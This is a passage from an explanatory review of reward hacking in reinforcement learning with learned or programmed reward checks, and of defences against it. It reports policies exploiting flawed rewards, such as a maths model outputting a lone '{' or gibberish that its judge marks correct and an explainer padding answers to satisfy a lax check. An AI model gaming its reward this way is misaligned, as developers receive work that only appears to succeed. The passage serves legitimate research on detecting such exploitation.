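In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended this work to Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and to a Minigrid task in which the agent visits objects in a given order. CLIP models, fine-tuned on recordings of successful play, provided the rewards by scoring the similarity between images and instructions.

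The models could give high scores to agents that had not completed the instruction. Scores stayed high when the researchers reversed a recording, cut it short, or negated the instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

The paper claims that agents can perform badly even when a reward model's precision is 98% on held-out data. This would be a strong example of held-out accuracy overstating how safe a reward model is to train against, but the published figures contradict each other. For one of the two models in Crafter, the paper gives both precision and recall as 98%. At most 4% of that model's verdicts could then be wrong, yet the paper gives its accuracy as 90%. The recall, accuracy and F1 figures are consistent if precision was about 62% for that model and 76% for the other. They also imply that about 16% of the test pairs were completions for both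 models, as one would expect if the models shared a test set.

Crafter is a poor test of false positives. The agent had to follow a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond, and none of them covered zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the list itself hindered the agent.

A more controlled experiment compared simulated rewards with false negatives to simulated rewards with false positives. The first kind omitted the reward at x% of the places where the agent should have earned one, while the second added a small, one-time false reward at x% of locations on the map. The false positives did more harm, but a map has far more locations than genuine subgoals, so the same x can mean many more false positives than false negatives. The paper's theoretical argument also suggests that false positives are worse, but it compares upper limits on the loss in performance, so it doesn't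 prove that they always are.

Their proposed correction, BiMI, changes the reward in three ways:

- The agent earns nothing unless the similarity score passes a threshold q, chosen so that about 90% of known completions pass.
- It earns the reward for each instruction only once. The original methods kept paying for the same instruction until the total reached a limit.
- The software reduces the reward for instructions that it detects very often.

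When an instruction's score passes q, the reward is 1 − f, where f is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which that score passed q. For example, an instruction detected at 40% of steps gives a reward of 0.6. The table shows results for one of the two reward models tested. The table's scores combine success rates on the subtasks and are comparable only within a column.

| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
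|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| One-time reward, reduced if frequent (BiMI) | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid and, together with a novelty bonus, gave the best result in Montezuma's Revenge. It hurt performance in Crafter because agents there have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the correction lowered the reward for repeating it. In Minigrid, BiMI without a novelty bonus also did worse than the novelty bonus alone.

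### When the reward and the true result separate

More recent experiments with language models track both the learned reward and a better measure of success. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Rules first compared each answer with the reference answer. If the rules rejected it, a second language model judged whether the two were equivalent.

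Fine-tuning improved this second model on stored data, raising its average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on answers that the rules had rejected. But the fine-tuned model was a worse reward than the original. The policy averaged 55.6% on maths benchmarks when trained with the fine-tuned model, 57.3% with the original, and 55.0% with the rules alone.

The 55.6% comes from the best point in training. After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned judge's rewards stopped matching the verdicts of GPT-4o, the reference judge, and the policy's accuracy fell. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or meaningless text, which the fine-tuned judge marked as correct.

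The study's results are also somewhat encouraging for completion classifiers. The judges that were easiest to fool wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A judge that outputs its verdict directly, as a completion classifier does, was much harder to fool with gibberish, and a policy trained against it showed no sign of exploiting it. But this was only one training experiment, and a classifier that resists gibberish could still accept an empty fridge as a completed task.

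*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong judge of medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76–82% of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. In one comparison, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Even the strong judge kept giving credit where the panel did not. The panel's score is not the true objective either, so both policies may have exploited mistakes that all these models share.

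These policies wrote answers instead of acting in an environment. They are evidence that a learned outcome reward can diverge from true success, but they don't show how often this would happen with an agent in a text world.

### Programmed checks can be exploited too

Replacing the classifier with a program doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation names exactly the features of the request that determined the decision. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so software could calculate which features mattered and give every explanation its true reward.

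The researchers then trained the model with flawed checks instead. One check tested whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three would have been enough. Its reward under the flawed check reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871.

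A language-model judge did no harm in the same test. A learned reward can therefore be safer than a programmed one if the program has a gap the policy can easily exploit.

Arunkumar and colleagues could partly predict the outcomes before training. They gave each check pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often it scored the worse one higher. The check that permitted padding made this error 21% of the time. A check that tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision had an error rate of 50%, no better than chance, but the model never exploited it. Every explanation soon received the maximum reward, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Predicting the type of failure therefore also required knowing whether a check tended to score too high or too low, and how quickly its rewards reached the maximum.

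The flawed check lowered the true score in all ten repetitions, clearly in seven, but by an amount that varied unpredictably. The audit exposed padding because its examples included padded explanations, and it would have missed a trick that nobody had thought of.

A task can be exploitable even when its checker is correct. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built an environment in which an agent reads settings and logs from a failed AI training job and diagnoses the fault. A program recalculates the right answer and gives partial credit. In an early version, a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000 because information attached to the prompts revealed the answers. After the researchers removed the leak, the same rule scored 0.296, compared with 0.676 for GPT-4.1 mini.

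Sagtani and Garg ran the keyword rule themselves, so their result doesn't show an agent discovering an exploit during training. But it does suggest an easy precaution developers can take before training, which is to run a few trivial scripts that cannot do the task and see how much reward they earn. In the kitchen example, a script that opened and closed the empty fridge would have exposed the classifier's mistake in one episode.

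### False positives that help

Not every false positive is harmful. As described earlier, AGILE's early false positives may have helped its agent start learning by rewarding near misses.

Agents in Montezuma's Revenge also received rewards for partial matches, but did badly. One likely reason is that these rewards stayed the same throughout training, while AGILE's classifier kept training on the agent's latest attempts and became stricter as the agent improved. The tasks also differed in how close a partial match was to success. A block next to the right square is usually one or two moves away, but an agent standing at a locked door without a key has to turn around and cross the room.

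### How well the defences work

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, switching to a one-time reward above a threshold raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 31.2 but slightly lowered the Montezuma score. The experiment changed both the threshold and how many times the agent was rewarded, so the effect of the threshold alone is unknown. A threshold that 90% of known completions pass controls recall but not precision. To control precision, a developer also has to measure scores on realistic failures.

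A strict threshold misses some completions, which matters most when an agent rarely succeeds. It also can't separate cases that the classifier scores alike. In the kitchen example, every observation containing the phrase scores about 0.96, whether or not the mug is in the fridge.

**Retraining on the agent's new states** addresses the cause more directly, and AGILE shows that it can work, but it requires a continuing supply of labels. If a validator adds n labelled observations of the closed, empty fridge to the kitchen data, the best output for an observation with the phrase becomes 190 / (198 + n). This drops below 0.5 only when n exceeds 182, unless developers give the new examples more weight. After that, a classifier that uses only the phrase would also reject real completions. To avoid this, the classifier has to learn where the mug is, and both it and the validator may need an observation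 from before the door closed.

Developers can also keep the classifier and correct its rewards for known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) did this for agents that learned from an automatic judge's verdicts. The correction raised success on three desktop benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points for a single agent, and by 1.4 to 8.5 points when each operating system had its own agent. But according to the paper, the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches different screens. Developers would then have to measure them again with new labels.

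**Ensembles.** A developer can train several classifiers and give a reward only when all of them output "completed". If three classifiers each had a false-positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong once in a million observations. If a fifth of each classifier's false positives were shared by all three, the rate would be at least 0.2%, which is 2,000 times higher, and the agent would learn to seek out those cases. Classifiers trained on the same kitchen data would probably all rely on the phrase. Training them on different inputs, or on labels from different validators, should reduce the overlap.

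Ensembles multiply the computation needed, and they miss more completions if every classifier has to agree. If three classifiers each had a recall of 90% and their misses were independent, all three would recognise the same completion only 73% of the time. How easily a policy can exploit an ensemble also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. The maths system in *From Accuracy to Robustness* accepted an answer if it passed either the rules or the model, so the policy only had to fool the model.

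A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to the validator. If it abstains on 2% of a million observations, the validator has to check 20,000. Abstaining helps with borderline cases, and a separate test for unfamiliar text might catch a lone "{". Neither would catch the agent at the empty fridge, because the text there looks ordinary and the classifier's confidence is high.

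The original validator can review a random sample of the episodes the classifier approved. If a share s of them are false successes, a sample of k episodes contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. To have a 95% chance of finding one, a developer needs 59 episodes when s is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. Exploitation becomes easier to detect as it spreads, so small, regular checks of recent episodes are worthwhile. Each instruction needs its own sample, or a problem with one instruction could go unnoticed among hundreds.

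There is good evidence that this defence can detect exploitation. Researchers discovered the problem in both the maths and the rubric experiments by comparing rewards with a more reliable judge. Detection doesn't repair the policy, but it lets developers return to an earlier copy. With the fine-tuned maths judge, the best earlier copy was still slightly better than the policy trained with rules alone. Developers also have to check some rejected episodes to find missed completions.

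None of these methods reliably finds an error that the classifier has copied from its validator. If the validator accepts a closed fridge as proof that the mug is inside, its new labels and spot checks will repeat the mistake. A validator that reads only what the agent saw may not have enough information to detect the error. *ProRe* (2025), a reward system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, addresses this by sending other agents to inspect the environment after an attempt. In the kitchen, such an agent would open the fridge and look for the mug.

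An inspection takes extra steps, and it can't be used on stored recordings because it requires a live environment. It also can't recover facts that left no trace, such as whether the agent closed the drawer slowly.
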